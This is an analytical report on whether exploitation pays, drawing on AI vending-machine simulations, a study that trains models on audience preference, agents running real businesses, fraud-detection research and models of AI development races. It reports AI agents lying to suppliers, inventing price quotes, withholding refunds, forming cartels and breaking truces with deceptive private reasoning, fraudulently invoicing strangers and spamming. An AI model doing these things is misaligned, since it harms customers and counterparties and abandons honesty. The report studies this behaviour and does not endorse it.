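Users turned against ChatGPT within a day, but the measurable loss after the first weekend was about 2% of its daily US users. Its US audience was down 12% for the year by early June, but it had been shrinking since before the contract, and nobody has separated the contract's effect from the existing decline. Worldwide, ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Grok's users did not turn against it in the first two months, and when they later left, the scandal was probably not the main reason.

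A 2% loss is a weak deterrent even if it is permanent. At a 10% discount rate, permanently losing 2% of its income costs a company as much as losing ten weeks' income once. In the basic condition for exploitation to pay, a correction costs ten years' income.

Customers may have more effect by rewarding careful companies than by punishing careless ones. Relative to its size, Claude gained far more users than ChatGPT lost, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large and a small fraction of it could double Claude's. But Anthropic's refusal was front-page news for days, and most careful decisions get much less attention. A company that quietly decides not to launch an image editor because people might abuse it will rarely reach the top of the App Store as a result.

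## AI agents competing in simulated markets

ChatGPT's losses in February 2026 are hard to interpret because nobody can observe the same month without the Pentagon contract. In a simulated market, researchers can run the same year several times and read the reasoning an AI model writes before it acts. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has had models run competing vending machines. Two Stanford researchers have trained models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users.

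### One vending machine for one year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make as much money as it can. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even a trusted one can go out of business. Customers sometimes write in to demand refunds.

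In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, each model uses a human pseudonym, which hides its identity from its rivals but not the fact that it is an AI system.

Very little misconduct carries a penalty. A model is eliminated if it fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Models can report a rival to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). One model reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. A model that cheats a rival mainly risks retaliation from that rival.

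### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its solo simulated year with an average of $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Inc. reported. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. According to Claude World, it also got 40% off from a supplier after saying it bought "exclusively from you" while ordering from others. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

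Its successor, Opus 4.7, made $10,937 on its own, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made $7,524. But when the two competed in the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented quotes from other suppliers when it negotiated, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels, so it didn't always treat its customers well.

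Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying seen in those models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and in one case it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% under an agreement with rivals. It did much worse than its predecessors when it ran alone, and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Its restraint may have been shallow. When it turned down a chance to cheat, its written reasoning tended to mention possible punishment, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about ethics and integrity.

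Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 but still lost to it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Neither rival ever proposed a cartel, but Fable 5 did, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

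### Eleven broken truces

In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a price one cent lower can win most of the sales. If 300 people want a drink and all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14, it sells nearly all 300 and makes about $192, until the others respond. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and cut its own prices too, so Sol's advantage did not last.

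Opus 5 later proposed that each machine sell different products. It rejected another price floor because that might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It also offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week, during which both of Kimi's rivals undercut it.

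However, the number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm to customers, because breaking a truce in a price war makes drinks cheaper. Customers lost more from Opus 5's refusal to pay refunds. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while Sol paid $655.

Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead credited Opus 5 with the highest balance in the competition, $11,182. TechRepublic also presented that figure as a competition result, though it also said that Sol had won. Andon Labs' own leaderboard shows that $11,182 is Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone.

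In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on three newer models. None joined a cartel, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

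| Model | Average alone | Arena result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | organised a cartel of all four sellers | lied to suppliers, withheld refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | lost to GPT-5.5 | invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | beat Opus 4.7 | true quotes, paid all refunds, joined some cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | outside the top ten | lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | some price-fixing, no lies found |
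| Fable 5 | outside the top ten | lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | second, about $7,000 | cartels in all six games, almost no refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | first, about $7,400 | broke two truces, paid $655 in refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | first, $10,530 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
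| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | third, $7,930 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | second, $8,094 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Arena balances from different months are not comparable, because the competitors were different.

### Did cheating make the money?

The table shows no obvious reward for misconduct. GPT-6 Astra made the most money alone and never lied. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than the two models it faced in September and came last of the three, though by less than $200. The three September models made about $26,600 between them without a cartel, about 50% more than the three July models made with cartels in every game, though the September models may simply have been better at running a vending machine.

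The refunds Sol paid give an estimate of how much an agent could save by refusing them. If Sol's $655 covers all six games, as Opus 5's $8.54 does, Sol paid $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. If it paid the full $655 in a single game, that would still be only 9%. Opus 4.6 gave a higher figure in its end-of-year notes, writing that "refund avoidance" had saved it hundreds of dollars. A saving of $300 would be about 4% of its balance. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,338 on Sol's average balance and ±$2,094 on Opus 5's, so a gain of $109 would be too small to detect in the rankings.

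Lying to suppliers probably paid better. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. This would save it $350 on every thousand sodas, more than three times what Sol paid in refunds per game. Andon Labs also says that the best models are good at finding low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Nobody knows whether the second supplier would have agreed to $1.00 if Opus 5.5 had asked for it without lying.

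Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and some of that difference may be because Opus 4.8 did not invent quotes. But most of its other failings had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". That is more than Opus 4.6 had left at the end of an average year. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods, and in the Arena it charged far more than its rivals for a Coke and kept the price up even when sales stopped.

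Opus 4.8 also earned much more with its reasoning-length setting at "High" instead of "Max", though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, forcing it to condense its records more often and lose information. According to a post on Backlist, Anthropic's own report on the model listed weak resistance to adversarial agents as a failing. GPT-5.5 had already shown that a model can be honest without being this gullible.

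A better test would run the same model twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an added rule to quote true prices and pay valid refunds. The difference between the final balances would measure how much money honesty costs, whereas comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 mixes the effect of honesty with everything else Anthropic changed between them. Such a rule might well work, because TechRepublic describes another benchmark, on AI managers, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

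### Training models to win customers

The vending models were already trained, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train a model on its audience's choices. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling electronics from Amazon, campaigning for real election candidates and posting about news stories.

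For the sales task, the model read a product description and wrote competing pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different personalities. Each customer wrote down some thoughts about two pitches and chose one. El and Zou used these responses in two ways:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. It discards the losing pitch.
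- *Text feedback* does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. This can teach it which parts of a pitch worked.

El and Zou then tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content.

"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3% increase in simulated sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

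These pairs need some care. The 6.3% means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. It also comes from Llama trained by rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The election figures combine a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. Only the social media figures all belong to the same model and method. Matching each gain to its own harm gives a less regular picture:

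| Task | Model and method | Gain over an even split | False content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 points | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% → 6.97% |
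| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. If the model wrote one pitch per product, that is about three more misleading pitches in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is unlikely to be chance. Across all tasks and types of harm, 18 of 20 measurements went up, so El and Zou's general finding does not depend on any single figure.

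It is less clear that the falsehoods won the customers. After training, Qwen's sales pitches were about 50% more likely to mislead, but customers barely preferred them. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A customer may have chosen that pitch for the invented detail, but may equally have chosen it for its livelier style, with the invention as a side effect. The main comparison is also between trained and untrained models, so some of the harm may come from the extra training itself rather than from competing for customers. Training the same models on randomly picked pitches would show how much.

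### What a simulated customer cannot do

El and Zou checked one result with human participants, who compared pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. They chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Simulated customers chose it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation seems to have predicted first impressions well.

But neither group ever received the product. A real buyer who orders a silicone case and gets a hard plastic one can return it, leave a one-star review and buy from someone else next time. Buyers in El and Zou's market can't make such corrections, so the study measured only what exploitation earns before they happen. In terms of the earlier formula, El and Zou estimated the gain from exploiting and set the exposure rate to zero. Similarly, training on users' thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic because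 people rated answers before experiencing the consequences.

Although Vending-Bench simulates a year of business, a model that refuses a refund keeps the money and apparently loses no later sales. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales, but does not mention how the seller treated earlier customers.

Suppose instead that a customer who is refused $3.50 stops buying, and that this customer would have brought in 25 cents of profit a week. Refusing then pays only in the last 14 weeks, because Andon Labs counts the money on the final day and the business is worth nothing afterwards. If the angry customer also persuades a friend to stop buying, refusing pays only in the last seven weeks. Klein and Leffler's cheating in the final round is the extreme case of this. Most real firms do not know their last day, so a model's behaviour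 in the last months of a simulated year is a poor guide to theirs.

In the Arena, reputation can work only among the rival sellers, who meet repeatedly under the same pseudonyms and can remember who broke a promise. Sol's one-cent betrayal drew retaliation, but Sol still won, and Opus 5, which broke far more agreements than Kimi K3, came second. The three models also differed in skill, so we can't tell from these results whether keeping promises is profitable. A more useful experiment would give customers a memory too, such as public reviews that follow a seller from one year to the next.

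### The same experiment with real money

Models often write in their reasoning that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Models might behave better with real customers. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, replies that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell simulations from real situations.

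Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives some support to his concern. The company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then sent invoices through the payment company Stripe, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and spammed them until one user complained publicly.

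After 72 hours, the seven businesses had earned no revenue and had cost nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices immediately, so the lack of revenue does not show that nobody would have paid. Almost every agent was also inactive most of the time, one for more than 40 hours at a stretch. Email providers had cut off one opportunity for exploitation within three days.

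Honest conduct did not make money that quickly either. In a test that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three newer models $1,000 for each of 15 real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising, sold nothing and came first with an average loss of $89 per business.

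## How long the windows lasted and what closed them

Andon Labs ended its test of real businesses after 77 hours, before customers or regulators had much time to react. Outside such tests, exploitative deployments have lasted from five days to more than nine years. The table orders them by length, except for the sellers of pirated software, whose starting date is unknown.

| Case | Start | Peak | Correction | Window | Closed by | Re-entry | Displacement | Kept gain |
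|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update HH | Apr 2025 | same week | Apr 2025 | 5 days | OpenAI, after users complained | easy | none | little |
| Grok's public images on X | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026, partial | 10 days | X | easy | none | any boost to xAI's sale price |
| Fake Amazon reviews | 2019–20 | within weeks | ratings fell, then Amazon deleted reviews | 1–3 months | customers, then Amazon | easy | many sellers copied | most sales income |
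| ChatGPT version GG | Mar 2025 | unknown | Aug 2025 | over 4 months | OpenAI | easy | none | users |
| AI-written web pages | varies | after 9–18 months | traffic fell within another year | 1–2½ years | probably Google | about $235 a site | ordinary businesses copied | past income |
| Cruise | June 2022 | Aug 2023 | Oct 2023 | 16 months | California DMV | hard | none | software, engineers |
| Workado | Nov 2022 | unknown | June 2024 | 19 months | unclear; FTC order came later | easy | none shown | all income |
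| Character.AI's chats with minors | 2022 | unknown | Nov 2025 | about 3 years | lawsuits and regulators | easy | none clear | $2.7 billion from Google |
| Scam ads on Meta | 2022 or earlier | unclear | none by Dec 2026 | over 4 years | still open | not needed | none clear | nearly all |
| Demand Media | 2006 | Mar 2011 | Apr 2011 | 5 years | Google | hard | Yahoo bought a rival farm | $86 million to early shareholders |
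| Spam-advertised pharmacies | 2007 or earlier | unknown | bank closures from late 2011 | over 5 years | mostly still open in 2012 | cheap domains, slow bank accounts | none clear | nearly all |
| Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" | Oct 2016 | unclear | Feb 2026 | over 9 years | California DMV | not needed | none clear | most income, driving data |
| Pirated-software sellers | unknown | unknown | Nov 2011 to Jan 2012 | unknown; 10 weeks once accounts froze | card networks, after Microsoft complained | hard | unknown | past income |

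Some of these lengths depend on the start date chosen. Cruise's window, for example, could be 22 days instead of 16 months. The median length is between a year and a half and two years.

### Twelve months to detection

The table cannot include schemes that nobody noticed, so it is not a fair sample. Larger samples exist for ordinary fraud. The biggest is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey in which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked its members about people who defrauded their own employers. It uses 2,402 replies, each describing the largest such case the member had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

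The median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition but has stayed at 12 since 2022.

These durations fit the constant exposure rate in the earlier formulas well. If half of the surviving frauds end each year, 25% should last longer than two years and 12.5% longer than three. The survey's figures are 22% and 13%. Half ending each year corresponds to an exposure rate of about 0.7 a year. At that rate, and with a 10% discount rate, a firm that can't re-enter would gain from exploitation only if it earned about eight times what it would earn by operating carefully.

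The survey probably overstates the length of a typical detected fraud, because members chose their largest case and long frauds cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that ran beyond five years.

How long a fraud lasted varied widely with the perpetrator's rank and the method of detection. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, and those by owners and executives lasted 23. Frauds uncovered by surveillance had run for 6 months, whereas those that the police brought to the employer's attention had run for 24. Surveillance may not explain the whole difference, since the police probably hear about frauds that are larger and better hidden. Tips were the most common source of detection, at 43% of cases. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%.

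ACFE reports that 56% of the employers recovered none of the money after detecting the fraud, and just 15% recovered all of it, even though the survey covered only cases where the investigator was reasonably sure who had done it. A spammer's victims or a content farm's readers know much less about who is responsible.

### How Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed hidden fraud

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud at large US companies goes undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of these companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books they were taking over. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists also searched those companies for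 similar frauds.

Dyck and his co-authors compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting one.

Suppose 6% of Andersen's former clients were caught committing fraud, compared with 2% of other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny found every fraud among the former clients, then another 4% of the other companies committed fraud without being caught. Normal scrutiny would therefore catch one fraud in three. These percentages are invented, but the best estimate from the real data is also one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

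Both assumptions are open to challenge. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or its warning signs, though they might still have been unusually dishonest. In 2004–2006, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically detectable. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, the former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find than other companies in those years.

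The new auditors surely missed some frauds, so the second assumption is probably false. This error inflates the estimate of the normal detection rate, so the true rate would be below one in three. The small number of cases is a bigger weakness. One of the two measures behind the best estimate covers only 21 frauds, and the detection rate ranges from 29% to 52% across all four measures.

In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, though many of these cases are allegations that companies settled out of court. Dyck and colleagues divide 3.4% by a detection rate of one-third to reach their headline estimate that about 10% were committing securities fraud. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud alone would give about 7%.

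*Financial Crime and Punishment* (De Batz and Kočenda, 2023) cites a much lower estimate, that US authorities eventually catch and punish only 3.5% of false financial reporting. This figure is probably lower partly because it counts only cases that were punished as well as discovered.

Twelve months is therefore a typical window only among detected frauds. Workplace theft and corporate fraud are different crimes, but if two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, the typical one is never corrected.

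People with no official duty to look for misconduct are often the ones who expose it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more in exposing them than investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Much of the evidence about Meta, OpenAI and the spam pharmacies also came from leaked documents and staff who talked.

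### What exposure costs

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They added up the falls in each company's share price on the days when news of its case came out, then subtracted the part that corrected an inflated price and the part that matched expected fines and lawsuits. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms.

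For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, shareholders lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents to legal penalties and $2.71 to damaged reputation. Only 231 of the 585 cases ended with a fine or civil settlement for the company itself.

Whether this deters fraud depends on the chance of exposure. If one fraud in three is exposed, the expected extra loss is about $1 for each dollar of inflation. If only 3.5% are, it is about 11 cents. Karpoff and colleagues' own very rough estimate was 40% or more, based on comparing the number of enforcement cases with the number of companies that corrected their accounts. The loss also falls on whoever holds the shares when the news breaks, and earlier shareholders may already have sold at the inflated price.

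The share-price reaction to American cases is hard to measure because the news comes out gradually, over more than four years on average, and other events move the price in the meantime. It was easier to measure in Britain until about 2011, because financial regulators there said nothing before an investigation was over and then announced the offence and the fine together. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used these announcements to measure the whole reaction at once and found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

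But that was true only when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors. When the victims were people who did not trade with it, such as other market participants or those harmed by money laundering, the share price did not react.

Polluters also face small reputational penalties. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that share-price losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the average loss was 0.62% of share value, compared with 38% for false accounts. Brady and colleagues found even smaller falls in more recent data.

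The large estimates of how far share prices fall after news of financial crime are probably exaggerated. De Batz and Kočenda combined 480 estimates from 111 studies and found that researchers and journals had favoured dramatic results. The published estimates averaged a fall of 1.8% for each day around the news, but correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.5%. The contrast between victims probably remains after the correction, since a loss of nine times the fine, cut by two-thirds, would still be three times the fine. Markets also reacted particularly strongly to accounting fraud.

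Armour and his co-authors argued in a VoxEU column that since markets do not punish harm to third parties, regulators should fine it much more heavily than harm to customers.

### Do the AI cases fit?

Customers did not close any window in which the victims were mainly outsiders. Meta is a mixed case, because the people who lose money to scams are its users but the scammers are its paying customers. The nearest to an exception is the protest against OpenAI's Pentagon contract, where the possible victims were outsiders. It drove away about 2% of ChatGPT's daily US users after the first weekend.

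The other half of the prediction is less accurate. Workado, Tesla, Character.AI and the GG version of ChatGPT all put their own customers or users at risk, and those windows lasted from four months to nine years. Customers reacted within weeks only to HH and the Amazon products, whose faults were obvious in use.

This does not contradict the share-price studies, which start on the day an official or a journalist makes the misconduct public. They measure how severely a market punishes known misconduct, whereas most customers in the long-running cases did not know what the company was doing or did not think of it as misconduct.

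### What separated short windows from long ones

A dozen cases can't support much statistics. The most useful evidence comes from pairs that had a lot in common.

Card networks had the same power over spam pharmacies and sellers of pirated software, but most of the pharmacies survived, probably because complaints about them were less consistent than Microsoft's complaints about the software sellers. A single gatekeeper shortens a window if it has its own reason to act or someone gives it one, as when Taiwan threatened to fine Meta for unverified scam ads.

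HH and GG came from the same company within a month of each other and reached the same users. HH's flattery was cruder, and HH lasted days while GG lasted months. Visible harm shortens a window even when nobody outside the company has power over the company. The harm must also be traceable to the company, which partly explains the difference between Cruise and Tesla, although the permits that only Cruise needed mattered at least as much.

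The end of a window matters less when the operator can start again. Spammers replaced their blocked domains and stayed in business for years, whereas Cruise never got its driverless taxi business back.

The evidence that easy exit matters is weaker. Amazon's customers can buy a different product with a click, and sales fell after the bad reviews arrived. But people could leave Grok just as easily in January 2026, and its share of users grew. Being able to leave only makes a difference once customers know about the harm and care about it.

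Several cases fit these explanations badly. Google completely controlled where Demand Media's pages ranked in its search results, and anyone could see the pages, but Demand Media had five years before its traffic fell. Google probably needed that long to learn how to recognise such pages automatically. It also had mixed motives, because it was making money from the advertisements on them.

It is unclear what closed Workado's window. Character.AI's window is hard to assess because the company lost money throughout, and its strategy may never have earned more than a careful one would have.

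Grok is the oddest case because X restricted the public images before Ofcom opened its investigation and while the app was still gaining users. Public outrage, or fear of what regulators would do next, may have been enough to make X act. If the window includes Grok's own app and website, which X's restrictions didn't cover, it lasted at least five months.

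## Competition between frontier AI developers

Fake reviews and spam can make money for years without deciding who will dominate a market. Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, may be competing for a more lasting advantage. If a lead in AI can become permanent, a developer that saves time on safety would need to avoid a correction only until it secured that lead, rather than for years.

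### Why a racing developer cuts back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Teams also have a degree of *enmity*, which measures how much they mind a rival winning. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

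Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, their capabilities vary over the same range as safety, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. Both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. The two-team risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival sees that it has little room for precautions.

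In that model, each team makes a single choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Two developers compete for a decisive lead in some area of AI, which takes *W* rounds to reach at the safe pace. In each round they share a market worth *b* for their current products. A safe developer pays *c* per round for precautions (not the *c* of the earlier formulas, which was careful income). An unsafe developer pays nothing for precautions and works *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

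A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. In each round, there is also a probability *p*ₒ that outsiders find out it is skipping precautions and refuse its products, in which case it loses that round's income.

In this example, two developers compete for a prize of *B* = 10,000. Products earn them a combined *b* = 4 per round, precautions cost each safe developer *c* = 1 per round, and skipping precautions makes a developer *s* = 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe developer has a 40% chance of losing everything in a disaster and a 50% chance of being discovered in each round. All these values appear in Han and colleagues' examples. If the race takes 100 rounds at the safe pace, two safe developers each receive 50 per round from their half of the prize, plus 2 from products, minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An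 unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. It also averages 1.2 per round from products. With a 60% chance of keeping these gains, it expects 90.7 per round.

| Developer | Rival | Income per round, W = 100 | Income per round, W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 1.01 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 90.7 | 0.73 |
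| Unsafe | Unsafe | 45.9 | 0.90 |

In the short race, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does. Developers copy whoever is earning more, so unsafe play spreads until each developer earns 45.9, although each would earn 51 if all played safe. Retaliation does not help much, because a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up.

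In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's income, so current products matter more and safe play earns more against either kind of rival. With these numbers, unsafe play always earns more in races shorter than about 5,000 rounds, and safe play always earns more in races longer than about 14,000.

In the short race, the unsafe developer's expected income would fall only from 90.7 to 90 if outsiders caught it in every round, because it would lose its product sales but still win the prize. If it also lost the prize when caught, staying safe would be the better response to a safe rival once the chance of being caught during the race exceeded 44%.

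Han and colleagues calculate that in short races where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this dilemma arises when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. In that range, unsafe work spreads even though the developers would all be better off working safely. At higher risks, self-interest makes developers careful, and at lower risks they all gain by racing. These calculations include only the developers' income. If a disaster would also hurt millions of other people, a 10% risk could be profitable for every developer but far too high for the public.

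The dangerous range widens as more teams join. It also matters which teams compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe play was much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. This is probably not very reassuring about the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

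### When rivals can choose to slow down

Developers do not have to race at full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the model, a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. If both firms advance capabilities only as fast as safety, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms are better off at the slower pace only if that risk exceeds 10% a year, which is very high for everyone else to bear.

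When the risk is high enough, though, self-interested firms can slow down without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

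This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The difference is that their teams cannot react to what they learn about each other's conduct, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related model to show that both firms may race until disaster strikes if they are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or if each doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop.

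At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, their situation is closer to a problem of trust and verification than to Han and colleagues' short race, where each developer would keep racing even if its rival were certain to act safely.

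### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race on paid online participants. They recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished, and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

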